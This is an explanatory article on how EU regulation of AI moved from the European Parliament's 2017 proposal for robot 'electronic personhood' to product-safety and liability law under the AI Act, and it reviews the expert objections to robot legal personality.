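# How EU AI regulation moved from proposals for robot personhood to product-safety law

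## What does it mean to regulate a machine as a person or as a product?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It treats AI systems largely as products, which their makers must check before selling them. In February 2017, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider giving the most sophisticated robots their own legal status as "electronic persons", answerable for the damage they cause. The two approaches differ in who owes the duties. A robot that is a person in law can itself owe money to somebody it has injured, whereas a product can't owe anything, so the duties fall on the people and companies that make, sell and use it.

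### Legal personality

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings have it, and so do companies, universities and many cities. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers whether AI systems should have it too. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) quotes the paper's description of legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, including owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued in one's own name. The bundle can differ from one kind of legal person to another, and the list of entities that have one can change over time. A legislature could therefore allow a robot to hold a bank account and be sued without giving it the vote or a right to life.

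The company is the standard example of a non-human legal person. A bakery that is a company owns its oven and owes the rent on its shop. If its bread poisons a customer, the customer sues the company, which pays compensation from its own assets. The Open University points out that these assets are separate from the shareholders' own, so a shareholder's creditors have no claim on them. The company also outlasts the people in it. *Corporate personhood*, a chapter in a university textbook, gives the example of a customer who wants a warranty honoured after the employee who sold the product has left. The warranty still holds because the company made it.

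A company can act only through humans. Its directors and employees make its decisions, sign its leases and appear in court for it, and the law treats what they do as the company's act.

One argument for giving legal personality to a non-human entity is based on what the entity is like. Companies have goals and act on them, so, the argument runs, we can reasonably blame or praise them as we do people. The other argument is practical. Personality is a legal tool, and companies have it because it makes trade easier. Both kinds of argument can be made for robots, but they call for different evidence. The practical argument depends on where the robot's money would come from and who would act for it, since a claimant gains nothing by winning against a legal person with no assets. It hardly depends on what goes on inside the machine. The separation that protects a company's property from its shareholders'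 creditors usually also limits the shareholders' losses to what they invested, so a new legal person can shield the humans behind it.

### Before the harm and after it

If the machine is a product, both safety law and liability law matter. Suppose a teddy bear's eye comes loose and a toddler chokes on it. Safety rules apply before any such accident. They govern how firmly the eye must be attached, and an authority can order the bear withdrawn from sale even if no child has been harmed. They do not provide the family with compensation. Liability rules apply after the accident and determine who pays. They also give manufacturers a reason to be careful, but only to the extent that manufacturers expect claims to succeed.

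Whether a claim succeeds depends a good deal on what the claimant has to prove. Under fault liability, the defendant has to pay only if the claimant proves that someone acted wrongly or carelessly. The toddler's parents would have to find out what went wrong in the factory, such as a skipped test or a cheaper thread. Strict liability is a duty to pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

The EU chose strict liability for defective products in 1985, in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC*, known as the Product Liability Directive. The reason, according to its preamble, is that only liability without fault fairly shares out the risks of modern production in an age of increasing technicality. Article 4 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The claimant does not have to prove negligence, according to the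 summary of the directive on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Damage here means death, personal injury, or harm to private property above 500 ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro). A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, and a court considers how the maker presented it, what use one could reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation. A product is not defective merely because a better one appears later. Even if the claimant proves all three elements, the maker is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, or that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove the second defence.

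The proofs are manageable for a teddy bear, because anyone can test the toy for the defect. They are harder for software, because an outsider can seldom tell why a program produced a particular output. A program that changes after sale may also become defective only then, which is the situation the maker's first defence covers. It is also unclear whether the directive applies to software at all, since it defines a product as any movable thing, adds electricity, and does not mention software. A 2024 directive that does cover software replaces it for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

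### The New Legislative Framework

EU product-safety law follows a common model, the New Legislative Framework, which dates from 2008. It consists of a regulation on accreditation, a regulation on market surveillance, and a decision that serves as a template for later laws. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists thirty product laws that follow the template, including the AI Act, at number 28, and laws on lifts, fireworks, medical devices and fertilisers.

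The teddy bear has to pass through this whole system, which begins with **legal requirements**. According to the European Commission's *Toy safety*, the current law, a 2009 directive, protects the health and safety of children and those around them. It deals in particular with physical, chemical and electrical hazards, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity. Some of its rules are very specific, such as a ban on 55 allergenic fragrances, but most state an aim and leave out the technical detail.

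The detail comes from **harmonised standards**, technical documents that the Commission requests from the European standards organisations. EU law governs these organisations' work, but they are private, as Kaminski and Selbst stress in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. For example, the law requires that a small child should not be able to choke on part of a toy, and the standard specifies that a part that comes off must not fit inside a cylinder of a given size. Following the standard is voluntary. If a maker does follow it, the law presumes that the toy meets the safety requirements the standard covers, under Article 15 of the new toy regulation, which Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport* reproduces. A maker who uses another method has to show that it works.

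All this depends on the standards existing, and they take six years to develop on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). That may be tolerable for toys, but it is a very long time for a technology that changes every few months. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that it expects to cut the average to four years.

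The next step is **conformity assessment**, the check that the product meets the legal requirements. A toymaker can do this itself by applying the harmonised standards, or use a notified body, an outside organisation (usually a private one) that a national authority has approved to do the check. The maker then puts the **CE marking** on the toy. The marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the toy meets the requirements, though people tend to read it as a government seal of approval. The European Parliament's *Toy safety* explains that a toy needs the marking wherever in the world it comes from.

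Since the maker may well have assessed its own product, the system relies heavily on **market surveillance**, in which national authorities check products already on sale and can have dangerous ones withdrawn. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, and that the Commission itself considers market surveillance insufficient. Between April and June 2025, authorities checked toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% of these products broke the rules, and that 84% of those sent to a laboratory were dangerous. The authorities had chosen goods from outside the EU that they already suspected, so these rates don't apply to toys in general. They do suggest that a CE marking is weak evidence of compliance when nobody is likely to check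 it.

Most of the duties apply at the "placing on the market", when a maker or importer first makes the product available in the EU. Ashton notes that the Commission's own 2022 evaluation found this an awkward fit for goods that people repair or recycle, because they may have changed since they passed the check. Software that its maker keeps updating could raise the same problem.

The AI Act only partly follows the toy pattern. It also bans some practices outright (the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine), and no conformity assessment can make a banned practice lawful.

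### Who makes EU law

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then both have to adopt it. They usually settle the text with the Commission in closed negotiations called "trilogues". The process can take years. The Commission proposed the new toy regulation in July 2023, Parliament and Council adopted it in November 2025, and toymakers have until August 2030 to comply. The AI Act took about three years to negotiate. Amendments to the Act went through the same procedure much faster, and the Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

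The Parliament cannot propose a law by itself. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a majority of its members can ask the Commission to propose one. If the Commission declines, it only has to give its reasons. The 2017 resolution was a request of this kind, so it could not by itself have made robots legal persons.

The Commission can propose either a regulation, which binds people and companies directly, or a directive, which requires each member state to pass its own law. The AI Act is a regulation, but the EU has always used directives for product liability.

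Either way, the EU needs a power from the treaties, because it has only the powers its member states have given it. For product law it usually relies on Article 114, which allows Parliament and Council to align national laws so that the internal market, the area in which goods and services move freely between member states, can function. If France and Germany required different tests for the same teddy bear, the maker would have to satisfy both, and a common rule removes that obstacle. The article also commits the Commission to a high level of protection for health, safety and consumers. The 1985 directive rested on an older treaty article, but it too begins with the concern that different national liability laws may distort competition. Kaminski and Selbst observe that a great many legal questions are now treated as regulation of the internal market.

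The EU's power to regulate the internal market may not extend to creating a new kind of legal person. In 2003 the EU created the European Cooperative Society, a new form of company, and the Parliament argued in court that the internal-market power was the proper basis for it. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2006 because the law added a new form of company without changing the national ones, and so did not align national laws. It therefore belonged under a different power, which requires the consent of every government in the Council. An EU-wide legal status for robots might have faced the same problem, though a law that only required member states to adjust their own liability rules might have avoided it.

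### Timeline, 2016 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | A draft report in the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee suggests a status of "electronic persons" for robots |
| February 2017 | The Parliament adopts its resolution on civil law rules for robotics |
| April 2018 | Experts publish an open letter against electronic personhood |
| June 2018 | The Commission appoints the High-Level Expert Group on AI |
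| April 2019 | The High-Level Expert Group publishes its ethics guidelines |
| November 2019 | A separate expert group publishes its report on liability for new technologies |
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes its white paper on AI |
| October 2020 | The Parliament adopts a resolution on civil liability for AI |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| September 2022 | The Commission proposes the AI Liability Directive and a new Product Liability Directive |
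| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agree on the AI Act |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| October 2024 | The EU adopts the new Product Liability Directive |
| February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight prohibitions take effect |
| February 2025 | The Commission announces that it will withdraw the AI Liability Directive |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models take effect |
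| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act |
| June 2026 | The Council gives the Digital Omnibus on AI its final approval |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| December 2026 | The AI Act's ninth prohibition takes effect |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for member states to apply the new Product Liability Directive |

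## What did the European Parliament propose in 2017?

The 2017 resolution began in the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which set up a working group in January 2015 on the legal questions raised by robots and AI. The group also included members of the industry, internal market and employment committees. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote the report. RoboLaw, an EU-funded project led by the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, had published guidelines on regulating robotics in 2014. Delvaux may have drawn on RoboLaw, but her draft does not cite it, so it is hard to tell how much she took from it.

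### From the draft to the vote

The European Parliament's draft *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), dated 31 May, gives the Commission six options to explore for dealing with damage caused by robots. The last is a legal status for robots, under which at least the most sophisticated would become electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to make good any damage they cause. Delvaux went further in the recitals, the lettered statements of reasons at the start, writing that it was becoming more and more urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status.

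Other committee members were less keen. The first file of their amendments, the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), contains 132 from October 2016. Gilles Lebreton, a French member, wanted to delete both recitals on the legal nature of robots. Therese Comodini Cachia and Tadeusz Zwiefka, of the centre-right, proposed asking only whether the ordinary liability rules were sufficient, and the final recital follows their wording closely. Delvaux herself proposed dropping the sentence on legal status, but kept the idea that a machine might be partly or entirely responsible for what it does.

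The committee approved the amended report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the voting record that the European Parliament published with it. By then electronic persons had become a more distant prospect. Future Timeline (2017), a website about future technology, reported that month that members wanted the status considered "in the longer-term". The full Parliament adopted the resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February. On liability, it differs from Delvaux's draft in four main ways:

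| | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good damage | Are "responsible for making good any damage they may cause", and only "in the long run" |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | The Commission should evaluate whether strict liability or a "risk management approach" is better |
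| Effect of a robot's autonomy | The more autonomous the robot, the less other parties should answer for it | The more autonomous the robot, the more its trainer should answer for it |
| Compensation fund | Pays victims, and can also receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's work | Pays victims; the text mentions no other use |

The third change matters most. In the draft, people's responsibility decreases as the robot becomes more autonomous, which makes it seem natural to assign that responsibility to the robot. Paragraph 56 of the resolution reverses this relationship and adds that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Electronic personality could therefore only be an option for later.

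Sources give different figures for the size of the majority. In a press release on the day of the vote, the European Parliament (2017) gave it as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) give the same figures. But the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its database of legislative files, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, repeats those figures. The two sets add up to 604 and 609 votes, so they probably come from different ballots. The 396 figure is very likely the vote on the whole resolution. Parltrack also lists more than two dozen separate roll-call votes on parts of the text, and the 451 figure may come from one of those, but that is a guess.

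The committee's version had called for a debate on new employment models and a possible basic income, but the full Parliament removed that passage. Agence Europe quotes a tweet in which Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

### Why autonomy seemed to be a problem

Recitals Z to AI make the case for new liability rules, starting from the observation that some robots can learn from experience and take "quasi-independent" decisions. (The draft said "independent"; Max Andersson, a Green member, proposed the weaker word.) The resolution defines autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence, and describes it as purely technological. None of this requires a robot to be conscious, so of the two kinds of argument for legal personality, this is mainly the practical one.

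Parliament then argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool in the hands of its maker, owner or user. If a robot has worked out its own way of lifting patients and drops one, for example, the cause may lie in its design, its training, something it learned on the ward, or all of these. According to recital AD, the existing rules cover cases where the robot's act can be traced to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided it. Recital AF concludes that these rules will not suffice once robots make autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who has to pay compensation.

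That conclusion fits fault liability well enough, since a person who could not have foreseen an accident has probably not been careless. But it does not fit strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. According to recital AD itself, makers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. A legislature can decide in advance that the owner pays, as it can for a dangerous animal, so nobody needs to reconstruct the robot's decision to find the person responsible.

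In recital AH of its resolution, Parliament doubted that strict liability under the 1985 Product Liability Directive was enough, given what an injured person has to prove. It added in recital AI that a robot which learns from its own experience will behave in ways nobody can fully predict. Both are real difficulties, and a manufacturer could well blame a habit the robot learned after sale. But recital AH also states, wrongly, that the directive covers only manufacturing defects. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people have a right to expect, so a robot with a dangerous design can be defective even if the factory built it perfectly.

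In Recital AG, the Parliament separately argued that traditional contract rules did not work for machines that can choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude an agreement. This is one of the better reasons to consider legal status for machines, since a contract needs parties. However, the six options that follow are almost entirely about damage.

### The liability scheme

In paragraph 59, the Parliament asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" and listed six examples, (a) to (f). The six fit together as a package, though the Parliament did not present them as one.

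Under the first proposal (a), producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to insure against the damage their robots might cause, as car owners do. Car insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible (paragraph 57). A compensation fund (b) would pay when no insurance policy covered the damage.

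Under option (c), a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributed to the fund would get limited liability, meaning a limit on what they could have to pay. They could also get it by jointly taking out insurance. Option (d) leaves open whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once, when the robot goes on the market, or regularly during its life.

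Option (e) adds a public register so that a stranger injured by a robot could find out which fund to turn to. Each robot would have a number, and anyone could use it to look up the robot's fund, its contributors, and the limit on the fund's liability for property damage.

Electronic personality comes last, as option (f). The other five options could all work without it, but a robot that owes compensation needs money to pay it, so electronic personality could hardly work without those options or something like them. Under the draft, some of the money could have come from people paying a robot for its services, with the payments going into the compensation fund. The final text of option (b) still says that the fund should "not only" guarantee compensation, but it omits the second half of the sentence, which included the robot's earnings.

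Under paragraph 52, nothing in the scheme should restrict the amount or kind of compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except in cases of property damage. The law could therefore cap liability for a robot that damages a kitchen but not for one that injures a person.

### An example: the care robot and the fire

Suppose a care robot looks after an elderly woman at home. It has learned to warm up her dinner, and one evening it leaves the hob on and starts a fire. The fire causes 250,000 euros of damage to her neighbour's house but hurts nobody. No insurance policy covers the accident, and the robot's compensation fund, if the law provides for one, holds 100,000 euros.

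Under **ordinary liability** there is no fund, so the neighbour has to find somebody who is liable. If he proves that the robot was defective, its manufacturer pays the 250,000 euros minus the first 500, which the 1985 directive excludes. If he proves instead that the company that set up the robot carelessly ignored a warning about the hob, that company pays. If he can prove neither, he generally gets nothing, and he may have spent a good deal on lawyers and engineers.

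Under the **fund with limited liability**, the neighbour only has to show that the robot caused the fire. (The resolution does not spell this out, but the fund would have little point otherwise.) The fund pays him 100,000 euros, and he bears the remaining 150,000 himself, because the manufacturer and the others owe nothing beyond their contributions. Ignoring legal costs, he does better with the fund only if his chance of winning the full amount in court is below 40%. The manufacturer benefits when the neighbour has a strong case, which gives it a reason to contribute but also gives victims a reason to worry about the ceiling.

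If the robot is an **electronic person**, the robot owes the 250,000 euros. Someone has to appear in court on its behalf, and the neighbour can collect only what the robot owns. If it owns only the fund, he again gets 100,000 euros. Paragraph 59(f) does not settle whether he could then sue the manufacturer for the other 150,000. Such a suit would require the same proof of a defect as under ordinary liability. If he could not sue, electronic personality would leave him worse off than ordinary liability whenever he had that proof.

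If the same 100,000 euros is available either way, making the robot a person changes whom the neighbour sues but not how much of that money he receives. He would receive more if the robot had earned another 150,000 euros or if insurance covered the fire, but full insurance would pay him whether or not the robot was a person.

If the fire had instead injured the neighbour, and his injuries came to the same 250,000 euros, the ceiling could not apply under paragraph 52. He could take the 100,000 euros from the fund and pursue the contributors for the rest under the ordinary rules. He could also claim the full amount from an electronic person, but paragraph 52 would not add any money to the robot's account to pay him.

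### What the Parliament did and did not ask for

Press reports made the proposal sound stronger than it was. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons’* reported that committee members had voted to propose granting robots legal status. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* lists a Guardian headline from the same day, "Give robots 'personhood' status, EU committee argues". This coverage probably helps explain why people came to believe that the Parliament had voted to give robots rights.

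In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to study electronic personality for robots as one of six options, for the long run. The resolution was only a request, and the Commission replied to it later that year. Delvaux's draft included the phrase "specific rights", but the text the Parliament adopted did not. The status would imply some legal rights, of the kind a company has, because a robot that pays compensation would have to be able to own things. In the committee's press release, the European Parliament's *Robots* (2017), Delvaux spoke of ensuring that robots "are and will remain in the service of humans".

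The annex, which describes the law the Parliament was requesting, calls for compulsory insurance, a supplementary fund, and an evaluation of whether to apply strict liability or the risk management approach, under which the person best able to reduce the risk is liable. It does not mention electronic persons. The Parliament wanted the Commission to base the law on Article 114, the internal-market power, which may not have been enough to create a new kind of legal person.

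The requests also concerned robots with bodies. The resolution's list of features for a "smart robot" includes "at least a minor physical support", while the ability to learn is optional. A robot lawnmower that adjusts to the garden might qualify, but even a very capable program that only gives advice on a screen probably would not.

Much of the rest of the resolution is closer to ordinary product law. In paragraph 4, the Parliament said that a robot should need testing, certification and market approval in only one member state, with effective market surveillance. In paragraph 22, it asked the Commission to keep working with European and international standards bodies on common technical standards, partly to guarantee "a high level of product safety and consumer protection". These are familiar parts of the New Legislative Framework. Some EU product law already applied to robots, and *Civil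 law rules on robotics*, in The Parliament Magazine, mentions the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive.

Delvaux's draft had already asked for technical standards, but the passages on market surveillance and product safety came largely from the Internal Market Committee. In October 2016 that committee voted 35 to 1, with 1 abstention, to adopt an opinion that robots should be subject to product safety and consumer protection rules. This approach also had support in the plenary debate. Michał Boni, speaking for the Civil Liberties Committee, called for harmonised European standards, but he thought it was "not the time for strong regulation" and preferred voluntary principles and adjustments to existing law (European Parliament, 2017).

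Some of the technical requests would also have helped with the liability problem. Paragraph 12 calls for a "black box" in advanced robots that records what the machine does and the logic behind its decisions. The annex adds that investigators should have access to source code, input data and construction details after an accident. With this information, the neighbour in the example might be able to show why the robot left the hob on and so work out whom to sue. The Internal Market Committee had also wanted member states to be able to order recalls and punish infringements, but the resolution's paragraph on market surveillance leaves those powers out.

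## Why did experts object to electronic persons?

The Parliament had received expert advice against electronic persons before it voted. In 2016 the Legal Affairs Committee commissioned a study of Delvaux's draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She was open to other changes in the law, though. She thought robots that learn would make it harder to find the cause of an accident, and she looked favourably on the draft's proposal for strict liability. She wanted a human to be liable in every case, with insurance and perhaps a compensation fund to ensure the victim was paid. She could therefore accept much of the Parliament's scheme without electronic personhood, its last option.

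The resolution kept that option. In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first communication on AI. Nevejans feared that the Commission would take up the idea, so she wrote an open letter against it. She told colleagues in a call for signatures that more than 100 people had already signed (Nevejans, 2018, *AI and Robotics*).

The letter is dated 5 April 2018 (TechSPARK, *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity*, 2018), and its addressees included Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the Commission (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*). Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. By 8 June there were 257 (RENFORCE Blog, *Legal Status of Robots*, 2018). Two of the best known were Noel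 Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. Roboticists know what robots can do but have no special authority on the law of companies or trusts, so the number of signatories is weak evidence for the letter's legal arguments.

### What robots could do

The signatories disputed the premise that nobody could prove who was liable for what a self-learning robot did. They attributed it to "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" (quoted in Gizmodo), a superficial understanding of unpredictability, and science fiction.

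The experts had a point. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning suggested that one could still trace the human involvement in what robots did. The law has also dealt with unpredictable behaviour before. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that a cat makes autonomous decisions too, but we do not hold it legally responsible. Avila Negri (2021) later added in *Robot as Legal Person* that unpredictability does not show that a machine is autonomous, because machines under direct human control can also produce unpredictable results.

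But the signatories also overstated what the Parliament had said. In the resolution, the Parliament accepted that existing rules work where someone can trace a robot's act to a specific human, and it left electronic persons for "the long run". Delvaux replied that the experts had read only part of her report, which asked the Commission to study the status, not to create it, according to Hansens in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She was surprised because some of them had apparently contributed to the work behind the report.

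An objection based on what robots could do in 2018 also gets weaker as robots improve. The difficulty of proving a claim depends less on how sophisticated the machine is than on how much outsiders can find out about it. A victim may be worse off with a crude program that nobody outside the company can inspect than with a sophisticated one that keeps a good log.

### Human rights for robots

In the letter, the signatories also rejected three existing legal models for a robot's status. They argued that a robot with the status of a natural person, meaning a human being, would have rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, which would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The headline of Cuddy (2018), *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, came from this argument. In her study, Nevejans had imagined a farm robot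 that demands leave and a care robot that wants a salary before it will look after an elderly person.

The Parliament had not proposed this. Delvaux told Leaders League in *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018) that the status would work "a little bit like the legal personality of companies", and that a robot is and will remain a machine. Companies are legal persons but have no right to holidays. Similarly, the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that the United Nations was a legal person, but that this did not give it the rights of a state. The argument was stronger against the draft that Nevejans was studying in 2016, which included "specific rights" and payments for robots' work.

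A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) gives a more cautious version of the worry. It warns of a "humanization trap", in which legislators who make robots legal persons then have to justify denying them worker protection or constitutional rights. This warning concerns what people might demand later and does not show that the status itself would break human rights law. As a solution, the post proposes *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, a German concept under which an entity has only the legal capacities its function requires.

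### The company and the trust

Delvaux had the company in mind as the model for electronic persons, so the objection to that model matters more. The signatories argued that a company has humans to represent and direct it, and that a robot does not.

A legislature can fill that gap quite easily. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, which cannot appear in court, and lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011 citizens used this rule to stop a provincial government from expanding a road that was damaging a watershed. A law on electronic persons could likewise name someone to represent each robot. Delvaux seems to have assumed something similar, since she told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it.

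Nevejans had anticipated this reply in her study. She argued that if a human acts for the robot, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If no human does, the robot has to take part in legal life by itself, which she thought impossible for a machine without consciousness or a will of its own. Her second point is doubtful, because trading programs already make and accept offers without being conscious. Her first is much harder to answer, because a company is clearly useful to the people behind it, but it is not obvious what an electronic person would do for anybody.

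Delvaux answered that personhood could be a way to raise a fund for victims when no one is liable. Supporters also suggested compulsory insurance, paid for from the wealth a robot accumulates during its working life. But neither the fund nor the insurance requires the robot to be a person. A care robot's fees would normally go to the company that owns it, so paying them into the robot's own account just charges the owner indirectly. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, had already written in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017) that personhood was "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". He liked much of the rest of the report, including its call for an agency to recommend standards, and wanted safety certification for everything from drones to care robots.

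The last model is the trust, in which a trustee holds property for somebody else's benefit. A trustee could, for instance, look after a robot's compensation money. The signatories replied that trusts are extremely complex, would not solve the question of liability, and would still need a human trustee, according to the text in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*. It is odd to reject the company model because a robot has no human behind it and then reject the trust because it would need one. The objection about liability is better, because a trust can hold money for victims but another rule must determine when the trustee has to pay them.

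### Robots as liability shields

The most serious objection, which Nevejans made to the journalist Delcker but not in the letter she wrote, is that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Sharkey similarly called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility".

The evidence that manufacturers wanted the status is mixed. Delcker reports that some supported it. But when Delvaux's draft came out in 2016, Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, the German engineering industry association, said electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10. He thought the scheme would be very bureaucratic and would stunt the development of robotics, according to Fortune (2016).

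The status could have protected manufacturers whether or not they wanted it to. In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, explains that a robot with its own legal personality would shield its manufacturer and user from liability, as a company shields its shareholders. Victims would bear the cost of accidents, and the manufacturer would lose its incentive to prevent them. Yet the manufacturer may be the only party that can prevent them, because the same software controls every robot of a given model and the user can't change it. A fund or compulsory insurance solves this only up to its limit, as the care-robot example showed. Wagner adds that legislators who want to cap liability should do so directly rather than hide the cap in a new kind of person. The Parliament had listed limited liability openly, as a separate option.

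Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a similar argument in 2017. They accepted that a legislature can make a robot a legal person and choose the robot's rights and duties one by one, but they objected to the likely results. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, describes these results as two kinds of abuse: people could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and robots could violate people's rights without anyone having to answer for it.

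They use the International Tin Council to show how the first abuse might work. A group of states set up the Council as a separate legal person, and it borrowed money to control the price of tin. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the states, but the House of Lords found no rule that made the states liable. Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they do so rarely and unpredictably.

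The second abuse could occur even if nobody planned it. A law could require the manufacturer to fund the robot's account, but the money could run out and leave the next victim with nothing. The law has other ways to deal with a human who can't pay, from an apology to prison, but these make no sense for a robot.

This is a strong case against creating electronic persons carelessly, but a weaker one against a well-drafted law. The Tin Council's creditors lost because no rule made its member states liable for its debts. A law on electronic persons could include such a rule for manufacturers, though the resolution left this open. Delvaux acknowledged the worry that companies might take bigger risks, and said she preferred the risk management approach.

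### Accountability without full personality

Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, thinks that both sides treated two questions as one: whether a robot should be a legal person, with rights and duties of its own, and whether the law should recognise it as an "accountable agent", which can create rights and duties for someone else. Roman law treated slaves as things, but they did business for their masters. A master could give a slave a sum of money or property, called a *peculium*, to trade with. The slave's trading partners could claim against this sum, and the master did not risk ruin. Pagallo suggests a digital version for shared self-driving cars, similar to the public funds that compensate victims of road accidents.

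On this view, the letter's list of models is incomplete, and its emphasis on human rights is irrelevant to much of commercial law. Suppose a seller's software offers a machine worth 10,000 euros for 10 euros, and the buyer must have realised this was a mistake. Pagallo thinks the seller should be able to have the contract annulled, as with a human mistake, whether or not the software is conscious, but that this is difficult if the law treats the software as a mere tool.

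Pagallo's reply to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant is less convincing. He points out that children and rivers can have legal personality without being accountable for what they do. But the three were asking whether it would be wise to give the status to machines that sign contracts or drive cars, which rivers do not do. The *peculium* is also limited in the same way as the Parliament's fund, so a victim whose losses exceed it faces the same problem. Pagallo considers the value of these schemes an empirical question and would test them in special zones like those the Japanese government has set up for robots. Even so, he advises against full legal personality in the medium term, and notes that the Commission's April 2018 announcement on AI did not mention electronic persons.

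Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law in Frankfurt, goes further. His *Digital Personhood?* (2018) proposes a limited legal status for software that makes unpredictable decisions on a company's behalf. The software could make contracts for the company, and its misbehaviour would itself count as a breach of duty for which the company was liable. A victim would not have to identify a careless employee, and the company could not escape liability by blaming the software. This is perhaps the best version of the idea, but Nevejans's "vicarious liability for the robot" would give the victim much the same protection without changing the robot's status.

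Teubner and Wagner both treat legal personality as a technical device that implies nothing about a robot's moral worth, but they disagree about whether to use it. The argument therefore can't only be about science fiction.

### The EU's power to act

At the Utrecht seminar on 28 May 2018, Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality. The RENFORCE Blog reports the argument that the EU might one day use Article 114, its internal-market power, but that an entirely new EU regime of civil law for robots would be difficult to create. The 2006 judgment on the European Cooperative Society supports this doubt because it placed a new form of company outside Article 114.

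Funding would not remove this obstacle, but it concerns who may create the status, not whether the status is a good idea. A member state could still create electronic persons under its own law, and the EU might be able to if every government agreed.

### Which objections would money answer?

If every robot had unlimited insurance, the neighbour in the care-robot example would receive full compensation even if the robot's account were empty. Manufacturers would also have a reason to be careful if they paid the premiums and insurers charged more for dangerous robots. A flat contribution would not have that effect, because a careless manufacturer would pay no more than a careful one. The law could also keep manufacturers liable alongside the robot, so the electronic person would no longer shield them.

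But an electronic person this well funded would add very little, since the insurer could pay the neighbour directly. Nevejans's objection that the status is pointless therefore gets stronger as the funding improves. The objection applies to any electronic personality meant to compensate victims, and neither Delvaux nor the other supporters Delcker quotes had a good answer to it. It applies less clearly to contracts, where Pagallo and Teubner want the law to recognise what software does on someone else's behalf.

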